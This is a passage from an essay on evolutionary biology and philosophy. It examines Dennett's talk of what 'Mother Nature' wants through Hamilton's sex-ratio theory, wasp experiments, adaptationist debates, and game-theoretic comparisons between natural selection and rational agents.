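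Dennett also replied that engineers, dull or brilliant, differ from natural selection only in degree. The pond without pellets casts doubt on this. An engineer who has never come across a pellet can still imagine one and decide in advance whether the frog's detector ought to ignore it. Natural selection favours neither kind of snapper on that ground until pellets arrive and frogs begin to swallow them. Dennett could answer that engineers often fail to think of such cases. The Americans who designed the coin detector had probably never considered Panamanian money, so their intentions don't settle whether accepting a quarter-balboa is a mistake, just as the frog's history doesn't settle whether snapping at lead is one. But some engineers do consider cases that have never come up, whereas Dennett himself wrote that Mother Nature "wholly lacks" foresight, which is hard to describe as a difference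 of degree.

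## Does reading purposes into evolution predict anything?

Dennett's practical argument for speaking of Mother Nature was that biologists who refused to do so would miss a pattern in nature that "permits prediction and supports counterfactuals". A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if circumstances had been different. He was claiming that asking what Mother Nature had in mind lets biologists predict what they will find, and say how an organism would differ if its ancestors had lived another way. This is a stronger claim than that the language is short or vivid, and evidence can count for or against it.

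Five years later he seemed to take it back. Ringen had written that principles of optimality, which identify the best trait for an organism, predict that snails will evolve the best response to the flatworm that castrates them. Dennett disagreed. He thought the principles predict only that the snails will evolve the response or that they won't, which rules out neither outcome, and he concluded that "there are no guarantees, only the rationales of hindsight".

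### What hindsight can predict

The two remarks are compatible if they concern different kinds of prediction. In a 1985 article quoted in the blog post *Prediction in evolutionary biology* (2014), the American biologist George C. Williams rejected the demand that evolutionary theory should forecast future evolution. He said that predictions in his field are usually about organisms that already exist. A biologist recognises some of an organism's features as parts of the machinery for solving a problem, works out what other parts it would need, and expects to find them. For example, someone who discovers that a moth's ears are most sensitive to the cries of bats can predict that the moth does something useful when it hears one. Hindsight about evolution is enough to predict such a discovery, because the evolution has already happened.

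Dennett could still make some counterfactual claims in a similar way. He accepted that selection will spread a suitable variant if one arises. So he could say that if resistant snails had appeared in an infested lake, resistance would have spread there as long as it did not reduce survival or reproduction too much, though he could not say that resistant snails would appear.

This leaves a weaker claim than Dennett's 1988 wording suggests. Where suitable variants have arisen and selection has had time to work on them, we should be able to predict which variant we will find by asking what Mother Nature wanted. A fair test needs a trait that varies easily and a theory that gives a number, because a numerical prediction can turn out to be wrong. The sex ratio, the share of sons among an animal's offspring, meets both conditions.

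### What does Mother Nature want from a sex ratio?

In a species where one male can fertilise ten females and does nothing for his young, a planner who wanted the population to grow as fast as possible would choose to have very few males. If each female has four young, 10 males and 100 females produce 400, while 55 males and 55 females produce only 220.

Yet most species produce the sexes in roughly equal numbers. Fisher's argument, which appeared in Sober's reply to Fodor, explains why. In the planner's population, the average male would have ten times as many offspring as the average female. Mothers who produced sons would therefore have far more grandchildren, and the tendency to produce sons would spread until the sexes were equal in number. In *Extraordinary Sex Ratios*, the British biologist W. D. Hamilton (1967) stated the result more exactly, showing that the total effort spent on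 each sex becomes equal. If a son takes twice as much effort to rear as a daughter, the population settles at half as many sons as daughters.

The argument holds even if a few males do all the mating. Hamilton's evidence included bark beetles in which a male cuts a chamber in a new host tree and attracts up to eight females, while many other males attract none and die without mating. About half the young are still male. An observer who assumed that Mother Nature wanted as many beetles as possible would have wrongly predicted far fewer males. Hamilton also explained that producing fewer males for the population's benefit would not last, because a stray male that joins a mostly female group has so many offspring that the tendency to produce males spreads again.

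### When brothers compete

Fisher's argument assumes that males compete for mates across the whole population. Hamilton noticed that in many small insects they do not. In his model, n mated females lay their eggs on the same host, such as a fly pupa. The young grow up and mate there. The males never mate anywhere else, and the mated daughters leave to look for new hosts. A mother's sons therefore compete largely with their own brothers, which biologists call local mate competition.

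We can work out the best share of sons for one mother by counting. Let every mother lay the same number of eggs. Our mother's share of sons is x, and each of the others has a share r. Her success has two parts: her own daughters, and the daughters of any mother whom her sons fertilise. One of her daughters who mates with one of her sons counts twice, because the mother's genes then come down through both parents. Per egg laid, her success is

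W = (1 − x) + [x / (x + (n − 1)r)] × [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − r)].

The term (1 − x) represents her daughters. The fraction in square brackets is her sons' share of all the males on the host, and it multiplies the number of females available there.

A share of sons is stable if no mother can do better by departing from it when everyone else has adopted it. So we ask how W changes when x rises slightly above r, and look for the value of r at which it does not change:

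−1 − 1/n + (n − 1)(1 − r)/(nr) = 0.

The −1 is the daughter she gives up to have another son. The −1/n is the chance that one of her sons would have mated with that daughter. The last term is what the extra son wins from other mothers' sons. Multiplying through by nr gives (n − 1)(1 − r) = (n + 1)r, and therefore

r = (n − 1)/(2n).

With two mothers on a host, a quarter of the eggs should be sons. With ten mothers the share is 0.45, and it approaches one half as the group grows and the competition becomes more like Fisher's. With a single mother the formula gives zero, which Hamilton took to mean that she should produce only enough sons to fertilise her daughters.

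To see why a quarter sons is stable, suppose two mothers lay 100 eggs each. If the first lays 25 sons, the second does best by doing the same, which gives her 75 daughters and half of the 150 matings, for a total of 150. If the second lays 50 sons instead, she has 50 daughters and two-thirds of 125 matings, for a total of about 133. If she lays only 10, she has 90 daughters and two-sevenths of 165 matings, for a total of about 137.

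Hamilton's derivation was approximate. Taylor and Bulmer (1980) gave a more careful one in *Local Mate Competition and the Sex Ratio*, treating ordinary species separately from those, such as wasps, in which unfertilised eggs become males. In wasps, inbreeding makes a mother more closely related to her daughters but not to her sons, which slightly lowers the best share of sons. Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, correct for this by multiplying Hamilton's figure by (4n − 2)/(4n − 1).

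| Mothers on the host | Hamilton's formula | Corrected for wasps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

### What the wasps did

Hamilton listed 26 species of insects and mites in which brothers usually mate with sisters and broods contain very few males. A typical brood has 2 males and 19 females in the parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*, 22 males and 235 females in one fig wasp, and 7 males and 140 females in one mite. These figures agree well with the theory, but Hamilton took them from descriptions that other biologists had already published, so the theory explained them only in hindsight. A harder test is to change the number of mothers and see whether the share of sons changes with it.

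*Nasonia* is well suited to this. According to *The quantitative genetic basis of sex ratio variation in Nasonia vitripennis*, a female can lay more than 50 eggs on a single fly pupa. Her sons emerge before her daughters, cannot fly, and stay near the host to compete for the females as they emerge. The daughters have full wings and typically mate once before they leave. A mother can also control the sex of each egg by fertilising it to produce a daughter or leaving it unfertilised to produce a son.

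In 1980 the American biologist John Werren published a test that used two *Nasonia* females laying in turn on the same pupa. By the same counting as before, if the earlier wasp has laid 3 sons and 27 daughters, a latecomer with only 5 eggs to add should make all of them sons. They would then be 5 of the 8 males and could expect about 17 matings. If she laid one son and four daughters instead, her daughters and her son's expected matings would total less than 12. But a latecomer with 30 eggs to add should make only 6 or 7 of them sons, because with more than that her sons would mostly be competing with one another. Werren found that latecomers who added only a few eggs laid mostly sons, and that the share of sons fell as the latecomer's part of the brood grew.

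Later researchers put females together in groups of different sizes. *Differential gene expression is not required for facultative sex allocation* summarises their finding that a lone female lays just enough sons to fertilise her daughters, and that the share of sons rises with the number of females. The paper's own experiment tested wasps at three group sizes and found no difference in gene activity in their heads to match the change in behaviour. Biologists could therefore predict what the wasps would do without knowing how they do it, as Dennett expected of a good reading of purposes. *Genomics of sex allocation in the parasitoid wasp Nasonia vitripennis* reports that mothers also adjust the share of sons in other organisms, from malaria parasites to fig wasps.

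The wasps also depart from the formula, sometimes for a simple physical reason. Holditch, Ochoa and colleagues showed in *Sperm Limitation Produces Male Biased Offspring Sex Ratios in the Wasp* (2022) that *Nasonia* females short of sperm produce too many sons, because they cannot fertilise enough eggs to produce the ideal share of daughters.

Greeff and Kjellberg raise more serious doubts about fig wasps, which biologists have often cited as some of the best evidence for natural selection because they fit the theory closely. They repeat the biologist Steven Orzack's objection that many studies report only the average share of sons in each fig. The theory predicts what each mother does, which an average can hide. If half the wasps laid 10 per cent sons and the other half 40 per cent, the average would be the 25 per cent that Hamilton's formula gives for two mothers, though no wasp would have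 laid that share.

They also point out that a simple habit can look like a calculation. Some fig wasps lay mostly sons at first and then mostly daughters, and each wasp lays fewer eggs when others are in the fig. A wasp whose first 20 eggs are always sons might lay 180 eggs when alone, 11 per cent of them sons. If crowding cut this to 60 eggs, a third would be sons, although she had taken no account of how many rivals she had. Dennett would not mind this, since he thought that good behaviour usually rests on simple tricks, but it makes a share of sons that rises with crowding weaker evidence of fine adjustment than it appears.

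The prediction is least precise for a lone mother. Across 39 species of fig wasp, lone mothers lay about 12 per cent sons on average. A model that takes clutch size into account predicts less than 10 per cent for broods as large as theirs, presumably because it assumes that a male can fertilise more females than he can. Greeff and Kjellberg conclude that current models make no testable prediction in this case. Unless somebody measures how many females a male can fertilise, almost any small number of sons could count as "just enough".

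The evidence best supports the large effect. In a population where everyone lays equal numbers of sons and daughters, a lone fig wasp who cuts her sons to 10 per cent gains 80 per cent in fitness. Near the optimum, however, small changes in the number of sons make very little difference. When two fig wasps lay 210 eggs each, the best number of sons for each is 45, but any number from 42 to 48 gives at least 99.9 per cent of the best result. Greeff and Kjellberg think selection could still remove errors that small if conditions never changed, but conditions do change, so they expect wasps to vary.

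### Who benefits?

The prediction came from counting mated daughters. The derivation does not involve anybody's wants, and Mother Nature's wishes could not have replaced the counting, because we would not have known what wishes to give her. The planner who wanted a large population was perfectly rational, but she was the wrong agent to imagine. We know to imagine a mother who wants as many grandchildren as possible only because Fisher counted grandchildren.

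In one case from Hamilton's article, the right agent is the Y chromosome rather than the population or the mother. In species where males carry a Y chromosome, a father passes it to all his sons and none of his daughters. If a mutation on the Y makes sperm carrying it always reach the egg first, a male with the mutation has only sons. If males also compete for mates across the whole population, the mutant Y spreads although it is destroying the species. Hamilton calculated that if the mutation started in one male in a thousand and each female had two offspring, the expected number of females would fall below one by the fifteenth generation.

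Where mating is local, the Y chromosome cannot spread without limit, because a brood with too few females leaves males without mates. Hamilton worked out that, with n mothers on a host, the share of sons at which no rival Y can do better is (n − 1)/n, which is twice the best share for a mother. With two mothers, the population does best with only a few males, a mother does best with a quarter, and a Y chromosome does best with a half. Any of these could be the answer to "What does Mother Nature want?" To decide between them, we have to know which genes control the sex ratio and count how many copies they leave.

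The count also fits two descriptions. If one mother on a host lays 25 sons among her 100 eggs and the other lays 50, the one with 50 does better, by about 133 to 117. But a host on which both lay 25 sends out 150 mated daughters, while one on which both lay 50 sends out only 100. So we can think of the quarter of sons as the choice of a mother who wants grandchildren, or as a compromise between selection within groups, which favours sons, and selection between groups, which favours daughters. *Hierarchical Selection Theory and Sex Ratios* (Frank 1986) treats competition between brothers and selection between groups with the same mathematics. Both descriptions give the same numbers, so we can't use the numbers to decide whether the agent is the mother or the group.

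Kinship also affects the predicted sex ratio. Some wasps of the family Bethylidae lay eggs in groups whose members may be sisters or strangers. If they are sisters, a mother's sons compete with their cousins for mates, so she gains less when a son wins a mating from a rival. Biologists found that these wasps' sex ratios depend on both the number of females in the group and whether they are related. *Adjustment of sex allocation to co‐foundress number and kinship* (Gardner and Hardy, 2020) was the first paper to work out the exact prediction, which it did by including the effects on relatives.

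Without working out the numbers, we may not be able to predict even the direction of an effect by imagining a sensible mother. In 1973 Robert Trivers and Dan Willard suggested that, in species where the strongest males win most of the females, a mother in good condition should have more sons. Many researchers have tested this idea on mammals and birds, usually with a verbal argument instead of a model. Wild and West (2007), in *Sex Allocation Theory for Vertebrates*, warn that whether the population as a whole should have more sons or more daughters depends on details of the animals' lives that are hard to measure. For example, competition for food among daughters who settle near their mother counts against having daughters. We can't tell from a verbal argument whether this outweighs the consideration Trivers and Willard raised.

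Dennett could reply that we count descendants to find out what Mother Nature wants, just as we study a chess program's rules to find out what it wants. The pattern is also real by his own test, since one short formula covers broods of many species that would otherwise need a long list. But the formula contains no agent. Even if we allow Mother Nature a desire, von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, points out that attributing beliefs to her adds nothing, because "she simply does what she 'desires' to do". He agrees with Dennett that the physical stance would hide the pattern, but he thinks a simpler framework than the intentional stance would reveal it. This supports Millikan's view that biology needs purposes but does not need to attribute beliefs to Nature.

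The intentional stance does better when we take it toward the wasp, because the prediction then depends on what an actual animal can detect. The biologists Leonard Nunney and Robert Luck showed that females who cannot tell how many others are laying should produce a fixed share of sons suited to the average group. A latecomer who can tell how large the earlier brood is should adjust her share to it, as Werren's wasps did. Even so, we had to count descendants before we could say what the wasp was trying to do.

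### Guessing what a detector is for

Reading purposes into evolution is more useful earlier in an investigation, when a biologist has found a structure but doesn't yet know what to count. Dennett's best example is Braitenberg's suggestion, described above, that animals use the vertical-symmetry detector to notice when another animal is looking at them. Braitenberg arrived at this by asking what in nature would have set the detector off and ruling out plants and terrain.

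Dennett called this answer "speculative" and reported no experiment designed to test it. He mentioned that when the detector responds, the animal turns toward the pattern, and that a fish also prepares to flee. These reactions fit the idea, but they are also part of what it was meant to explain. Braitenberg ruled out plants too quickly, since orchids and snapdragons have flowers that are symmetrical about a vertical axis and face their visitors, so the same pattern might mean food to a bee.

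A proper test would check a prediction that does not already follow from the description "detector of vertical symmetry". If the detector's job is to warn an animal that another is watching, then symmetrical patterns should alarm a fish more when they are the size of a predator at striking distance than when they are much smaller. Species whose predators attack mostly from behind should have less use for the detector. Either prediction could turn out to be false, which would count against Braitenberg's explanation, and researchers would be unlikely to test either one without first asking what the detector was for. Some philosophers, such as Peter Godfrey-Smith, doubt that this help in finding predictions is worth the confusion that talk of purposes can cause.

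### Do the stories come too cheaply?

In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) grant that some adaptive stories are true. They object mainly that biologists accept a story before testing it, as soon as it is consistent with natural selection, and a clever person can always find one that is. When biologists also replace each story that fails with another, the habit described earlier, no result ever counts against the assumption that the trait is an adaptation.

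One of Gould and Lewontin's examples is an experiment on mountain bluebirds by the psychologist David Barash. He put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the resident male was away, once before the female laid her eggs and twice afterwards. The returning male attacked the model fiercely the first time and less each time after that. Barash thought this made evolutionary sense, since a rival can father the chicks only before the eggs are laid, and attacking him later would waste effort. Gould and Lewontin offered the more mundane explanation that the male had seen the stuffed bird before and had learned that it was harmless. Barash could have tested this by showing the model to some males for the first time after the eggs were laid. Gould and Lewontin added that other researchers repeated the work with eastern bluebirds and found no such behaviour.

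Barash's story made a prediction that came true, but it failed as evidence because a much simpler account predicted the same thing. Requiring a prediction that simpler accounts don't make is a stricter standard than requiring any prediction at all, and the prediction about Werren's latecomers comes closer to meeting it. Nobody would have expected a wasp to switch from nearly all sons to mostly daughters as her clutch grew, unless they had done the counting.

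Dennett answered in 1983 that such complaints count only against careless use of the method. This is a reasonable defence, but it does not help us judge a particular story, because a careless story and a careful one may look the same until somebody tests them.

In his commentary on Dennett's paper, *Adaptationism was always predictive and needed no defense* (1983), Dawkins thought that Dennett had conceded too much by defending the method at all. He had already described a case that shows both why he was so confident and the risk of that confidence. A honeybee that has found food returns to the hive and dances, and the Austrian biologist Karl von Frisch had discovered that the dance contains the direction and distance of the food. The American biologist Adrian Wenner accepted this but denied that other bees use the information. In *Constraints on Perfection*, a chapter of *The Extended Phenotype*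 (1982), Dawkins says that no adaptationist could have been happy with the idea that animals perform something so complex and time-consuming for nothing.

The adaptationists were right that bees follow the directions in the dance. James Gould, an American biologist (not Stephen Jay Gould), found a way to make dancing bees give directions to a place they had not visited, and the recruits flew there. Dawkins admitted that even if he had been clever enough to think of this experiment, he "would have been too adaptationist to have bothered", because he had been so sure that Wenner was wrong.

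## When does natural selection choose differently from a rational agent?

Fisher and Hamilton counted descendants to study sex ratios, but biologists often take a shortcut. They ask what an animal would do if it were rational and wanted many offspring, and they expect natural selection to have produced that behavior. Sober examined this shortcut in *Three Differences between Deliberation and Evolution* (1998) and called it the heuristic of personification.

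According to this rule, selection will favour a trait if and only if a rational agent trying to maximise its fitness would choose that trait over the alternatives. The rule fails if selection spreads a trait that the agent would refuse or removes one that the agent would choose. But it covers only variants that exist, and it applies only where selection, rather than chance, decides the outcome. If a snail species never evolves a defence against its parasite because no snail was ever born with one, that is not a counterexample.

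The rule works well when an animal's success depends only on its own trait and a fixed environment. Suppose hares with thick fur raise four young on average and hares with thin fur raise three, whatever fur the other hares have. A hare that could choose would choose thick fur, and thick fur spreads. Sober's objections concern social behaviour, where an animal's success also depends on what others do.

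### The helping game

Most of the argument has been about a game in which one animal can help another at a loss to itself. Okasha and Martens (2016) give a simple model in *Hamilton's rule, inclusive fitness maximization, and the goal of individual behaviour*. Animals in a very large population meet in pairs. A helper gives its partner b extra offspring and has c fewer itself, while a non-helper does neither. Offspring are always the same type as their parent.

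Let b be 3 and c be 1. An animal then gains or loses the following number of offspring:

| | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps** | 2 | −1 |
| **Does not help** | 3 | 0 |

An agent who wants as many offspring as possible will not help, because it gains 1 by not helping, whatever its partner does. If its partner helps, it gets 3 instead of 2. If its partner does not help, it gets 0 instead of −1. Two such agents each get 0, although each would have had 2 if both had helped. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma.

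To find out what selection does, we need the average success of each type, which depends on who meets whom. A helper always pays c, and it receives b whenever its partner is also a helper. A non-helper pays nothing, and it too receives b whenever its partner is a helper. So:

helper's average = b × (chance that a helper meets a helper) − c

non-helper's average = b × (chance that a non-helper meets a helper)

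Let r be the difference between the two chances. Subtracting the second line from the first gives rb − c, so helpers outreproduce non-helpers whenever rb is greater than c. This is Hamilton's rule, named after the same W. D. Hamilton who worked on sex ratios.

If animals meet at random, r is zero and helpers do worse by the full cost of helping. But individuals of the same type often meet more than they would by chance, which is called assortment. One obvious cause is that relatives, who tend to have inherited the same genes, stay near their birthplace. For full siblings, r is a half.

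Suppose that 400 animals in a population of 1,000 are helpers and that r is a half. Then 280 of the 400 helpers are paired with a helper, as are 120 of the 600 non-helpers. The chances of having a helper as partner are 0.7 for helpers and 0.2 for non-helpers, which differ by a half as required. The 280 helpers paired with helpers gain 2 each and the other 120 lose 1 each, so helpers gain 1.1 on average. The 120 non-helpers paired with helpers gain 3 each and the rest gain nothing, so non-helpers gain 0.6 on average. The difference is 0.5, which equals rb − c. If every animal also has one offspring regardless of the game, the share of helpers rises from 40 per cent to about 47 per cent in one generation, and it keeps rising until no non-helpers remain.

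The heuristic of personification gives the wrong answer here, because the rational agent would never help, while selection spreads helping whenever r is greater than one third. A biologist who relied on the heuristic would wrongly conclude that costly helping cannot evolve. The philosopher Jonathan Birch begins his review *Agents and Goals in Evolution, by Samir Okasha* with the Brazilian ant *Forelius pusillus*, whose workers close their nest each evening, some of them from the outside. Those left outside die in the cold, but their sisters are more likely to survive.

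### An agent who treats its choice as evidence

Sober noticed that his counterexample depends on what rationality requires. The case against helping relies on the dominance principle, under which a rational agent chooses an option that does better whatever the rest of the world is like. Some decision theorists reject this principle when the choice is evidence about the world.

Their standard example is Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone, or take both it and an open box containing a thousand pounds. A predictor who is nearly always right has put a million pounds in the closed box if he expected you to take it alone, and nothing if he expected you to take both. Whatever he has done, taking both boxes will get you a thousand pounds more than taking only the closed box. Yet nearly everyone who takes both gets only a thousand pounds, and nearly everyone who takes only the closed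 box gets a million. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that an agent should judge each act by how likely the good and bad outcomes are given that he performs it. By that standard, the agent should take only the closed box.

The same agent will help in the helping game if r is high enough. It considers how likely its partner is to help if the agent helps, and how likely if the agent does not. These are the same two probabilities used in the calculation for selection, so the agent's expected gain from helping is rb − c. It therefore helps exactly when helpers outreproduce non-helpers, and the heuristic gives the right answer for this kind of agent.

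The reply works only if the agent learns something new from its act. Suppose an animal already knows that it has inherited the helping type. In the population above, its chance of meeting a helper is then 0.7 whether or not it helps. Since its choice is no longer evidence about its partner, it has no reason to help. An agent whose choices match selection must therefore not know its own type and must treat its act as evidence of that type, in effect choosing which type to be rather than how to treat its partner.

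This agent is coherent, but it saves the biologist little work. She has to supply the value of r, which she can learn only by studying how the animals move and mix. Once she knows r, b and c, she can compare the two types directly.

### An agent who cares about its partner

A more popular repair keeps the dominance principle and changes what the agent wants. Hamilton suggested that an animal's social behaviour will look designed to maximise its inclusive fitness, which counts the behaviour's effects on the animal's own reproduction and on its relatives', each weighted by r. In *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, Grafen (2006) argued formally that selection tends to produce organisms that act as if maximising it.

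Okasha and Martens tested the idea on the helping game. They assumed that each agent tries to maximize its own payoff plus r times its partner's, and looked for the Nash equilibria, the pairs of choices where neither agent could do better by changing only its own choice. The only equilibrium is for both to help if rb is greater than c, and for neither to help if rb is less than c. The agents' choices therefore match the outcome of selection.

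They also found that this is not the only goal that works. The British biologist Alan Grafen had described another in 1979. His agent gives weight r to the payoff it would get if its partner acted as it does, and weight 1 − r to the payoff it gets given what its partner actually does. With r at a half, the three goals compare as follows:

| Agent's act, partner's act | Own payoff only | Own payoff plus half of partner's | Half weight on partner acting the same |
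|---|---|---|---|
| Helps, helps | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Does not help, helps | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Helps, does not help | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does not help, does not help | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last two columns, helping is better by 0.5 whatever the partner does. One of these agents cares about its partner, and the other is selfish but acts as if its partner will to some extent copy it. Selection in this game would produce animals that behave like both of them. Dennett could treat this as another case where two readings of a purpose fit all the facts. Someone who doubts that selection has purposes could answer that the facts are complete without either reading, since we can already work out from rb − c which type will spread.

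The two goals lead to different choices when benefits do not add up. Suppose that a helper loses 1 and its partner gains 3, that each gets an extra 0.8 if both help, as when two animals hunt together, and that r is 0.3. While helpers are rare, they meet other helpers 30 per cent of the time, so they average 0.3 × 2.8 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.14. Non-helpers average almost nothing, so helping spreads. But an agent who cares about its partner and faces a non-helper counts −1 for itself and 0.3 × 3 for its partner, a total of −0.1. If neither of two such agents is helping, neither will start. Grafen's agent uses the average that determines whether helping spreads, 0.14, and so it helps.

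For a wide range of social behaviour, there is an agent whose choices match the results of natural selection. It may not be the agent that first comes to mind, and biologists had to work out the results before they could identify it.

### When both players know which round is the last

Sober's second kind of trouble comes from repeated encounters. Suppose the same two animals play the helping game ten times. An animal can now play tit-for-tat, which means helping in the first round and then copying its partner's previous move. Two animals that play tit-for-tat each get 2 in every round, or 20 in all.

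Rational players who know there are exactly ten rounds will not do this. Neither will help in the tenth round, because there is no future cooperation to protect. Both can foresee this, so neither has a reason to help in the ninth. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they never help each other and end up with nothing.

Selection can give a different result. Suppose the population contains only tit-for-tat players and animals that never help, and they meet at random. A tit-for-tat player gets 20 with its own kind and loses 1 with a partner that never helps. An animal that never helps gets 3 with a tit-for-tat player and 0 with its own kind. If p is the share of tit-for-tat players, their average is 20p − (1 − p) and the others' average is 3p, so tit-for-tat spreads whenever p is greater than 1/18.

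This comparison is not entirely fair to the rational agent, who could choose any possible strategy while selection had only two. An agent who had to commit to one of those two strategies, and who expected its partner to play tit-for-tat, would also choose tit-for-tat.

With more variants, selection's result moves toward the rational one. A mutant that plays tit-for-tat for nine rounds and never helps in the tenth gets 21 against a tit-for-tat player, and spreads. Once it is common, a mutant that stops helping one round earlier gets 19 against it, while the common type gets 18 against its own kind. Help can disappear one round at a time. Rational players reach this result by reasoning before the first round, but a population has to go through every step, and it stays where it is if the next mutant never arises.

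The disagreement also depends on the players knowing when the game will end, which few animals do. If there is always at least a one in three chance of another round, tit-for-tat is a stable choice for rational players too. An animal that never helps gets 3 once from a tit-for-tat partner. Two tit-for-tat players each get 2 per round, and with a one in three chance of continuing, the game lasts one and a half rounds on average, so each also averages 3 in total.

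### When nothing is maximised

In the helping game with random meetings, the heuristic gives the right answer, because a rational agent would not help and selection removes the helpers. But selection leaves every animal with fewer offspring than before, even though it favours the more successful type at every step. When nearly all the animals are helpers, they average almost 2 extra offspring each. A rare non-helper gets 3, so non-helpers spread. As they do, the average falls, and it reaches zero when the last helper has gone.

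Natural selection can choose differently from a rational agent when fitness is frequency-dependent, meaning that it changes with how common each type is. There may then be no best type. Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males are aggressive and take females from blue males. Blue males guard their mates closely enough to keep yellow males away. Yellow males look like females and steal matings in the large territories of orange males. Each colour does well only when the colour it beats is common, so the most common colour changes every few years. An agent choosing a throat colour would need to know what the others had chosen, and its best choice would soon change.

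Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, notes that population geneticists tend to doubt that selection maximises fitness, whereas biologists in other areas still widely hold that organisms behave as if they were trying to maximise theirs. Both groups can be right when a population has settled into a stable state. For example, when two wasp mothers lay their eggs on the same host, the population settles at a quarter sons. Each mother then behaves like a maximiser, because she does as well as she can given what the others do, but selection has left the population's output well below what it could be.

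### A lottery that no rational agent would choose

The economist Arthur Robson found a case in which natural selection favours a choice that a rational agent would refuse, even though no individual helps or harms another. The philosopher of science Samir Okasha discusses it in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), and Birch's review explains it.

An organism must choose between two lotteries. Lottery A gives it 1 or 9 offspring with equal probability, and Lottery B gives it 1 or 8 with equal probability. Anyone who prefers more offspring to fewer should choose A, since its low outcome is the same as B's and its high outcome is better. But suppose the outcome of A depends on something like the weather, so all the organisms that chose it get 9 in a good year and 1 in a bad year. The outcome of B is independent for each organism, so in any year about half of those that chose it get 8 and half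 get 1.

Organisms that choose B multiply by 4.5 every year. Those that choose A multiply by 9 in a good year and by 1 in a bad year. Over one good year and one bad year, the A line multiplies by 9 and the B line by 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25. After five good and five bad years, the B line has grown more than fifty times as much as the A line. Growth multiplies from year to year, so a bad year that affects a whole line reduces its long-run growth more than a good year of the same size increases it.

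Okasha argues that many supposed examples of selection producing irrational behaviour, including the helping game, disappear when we choose a better goal for the agent. The example with A and B remains, because no goal that always counts more offspring as better could lead an agent to choose B over A. He also shows that the same pressure could give a population another well-known inconsistency, in which adding the same prize to two options reverses the agent's preference between them.

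Birch suggests that this is a conflict of interest between the gene and the organism. He compares the gene to an investor who has shares in many companies and does not mind if one fails, as long as they do not all fail together. Such an investor might persuade the companies to take on costs that none would choose alone. This restores a rational agent, but the agent is now the gene rather than the organism.

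Robson and the economist Larry Samuelson used the distinction to explain why people fear epidemics and air accidents more than driving and bad diets. They suggested that risks we cannot control tended to strike everyone at once, so our ancestors evolved to dread them. Birch calls this a speculation that deserves testing. A rival explanation is that people overestimate their own skill, which would explain why driving seems safer without appealing to Lottery B.

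### Is the agent the organism or selection?

Huneman (2020), in *Exploring the Conceptual Foundations of Post‑Hamiltonian Evolutionary Biology*, observes that evolutionary theorists often talk as if natural selection were choosing the best-adapted traits, or as if organisms were deciding on the best strategy. Okasha's book separates these two ways of talking. Saying that a cuckoo chick wants to be rid of its rivals treats an evolved organism as the agent, while saying that Mother Nature gave the chick its behavior in order to get rid of rivals treats selection as the agent. The heuristic of personification treats the organism as the agent, although people often use it to defend treating selection as one.

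Okasha defends the first habit within limits and doubts the second. In Birch's summary, the reasons are that selection is not an agent, is not directed at a goal, and reliably maximises a quantity only under restrictive assumptions. The examples above support the last point. With random meetings, selection in the helping game leaves everyone with fewer offspring. In the repeated game, the outcome depends on whether tit-for-tat players start as more or less than one eighteenth of the population.

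The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought that a goal-directed process can reach the same result by different routes and from different starting points, and that it corrects itself when disturbed, as the regulation of water in human blood does. Some episodes of selection would pass this test. For example, a wasp population that has drifted away from a quarter sons will tend to return to that proportion. But Nagel also wanted to exclude processes such as a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl, which returns to the same place by physical law. It is hard to say what makes the wasps' return more like the regulation of blood water than like the marble's return, unless we count the wasps' own goals, which belong to organisms rather than to selection.

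Dennett could answer that we have credited Mother Nature with the wrong desire, and that she wants whichever type leaves more offspring under present conditions, not large populations or high averages. With that desire she chooses correctly in every example so far, and she even chooses Lottery B if we let her look far enough ahead. But this makes her want whatever wins, so we cannot be wrong about her, and we cannot use her desire to predict which type will win. Attributing a goal to an organism is more informative, because we can suppose that it aims to maximise inclusive fitness and find that it behaves otherwise.

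Okasha holds that an organism can be treated as an agent only if it has unity of purpose, meaning that its evolved traits all contribute to one overall goal. Most organisms meet this condition fairly well. For example, a bird's eyes, wings and fear of hawks all help it survive and reproduce. Most animal groups do not meet it, because selection within the group sets the members' interests against one another. Okasha makes an exception for groups in which something has suppressed that competition, such as the cells of a body and perhaps the most advanced insect colonies.

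Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, cites the biologist David Haig's insight that the genes an offspring gets from its father have different interests from those it gets from its mother. In a version of the helping game, suppose that an unborn mammal could give up 1 unit of its own success to add 3 units to the success of a later litter that its mother has by another male. A gene from the mother has an even chance of having a copy in each of those later young, so it would lose 1 unit and gain 1.5 on average. A gene from the father has no copies there through him, so it would lose 1 and gain nothing. If we treat the animal as a single agent, no answer to what it should want suits both genes.

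Birch thinks unity of purpose cannot be the whole reason for treating something as an agent. The parts of a watch work together for one purpose, but nobody describes the watch as rationally pursuing a goal. He suggests we treat organisms as agents because they are well adapted and also behave flexibly, so they face something like real choices. A gene faces no such choices. When biologists talk of a gene "choosing" its form, they are replacing a complicated change in a population with a simpler story. Birch does not apply this point to Mother Nature, but it fits at least as well there. Mother Nature also stands for a change in a population, and nothing in that change resembles an animal choosing between two actions.

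### The exchange of 2019

In 2019 the journal *Metascience* published a symposium on Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, with comments by Dennett, the biologist Andy Gardner and the philosopher Hannah Rubin, and Okasha's *Reply to Dennett, Gardner and Rubin*. In a passage that the bookseller Abbey's reprints on its page for the book, Dennett praised its clarity and caution and predicted that biologists might fall back on it when they find themselves "unable to resist both function talk and agent talk". Dennett had long argued that biologists cannot resist such talk, so this was high praise for a book whose author distrusts one of the two kinds.

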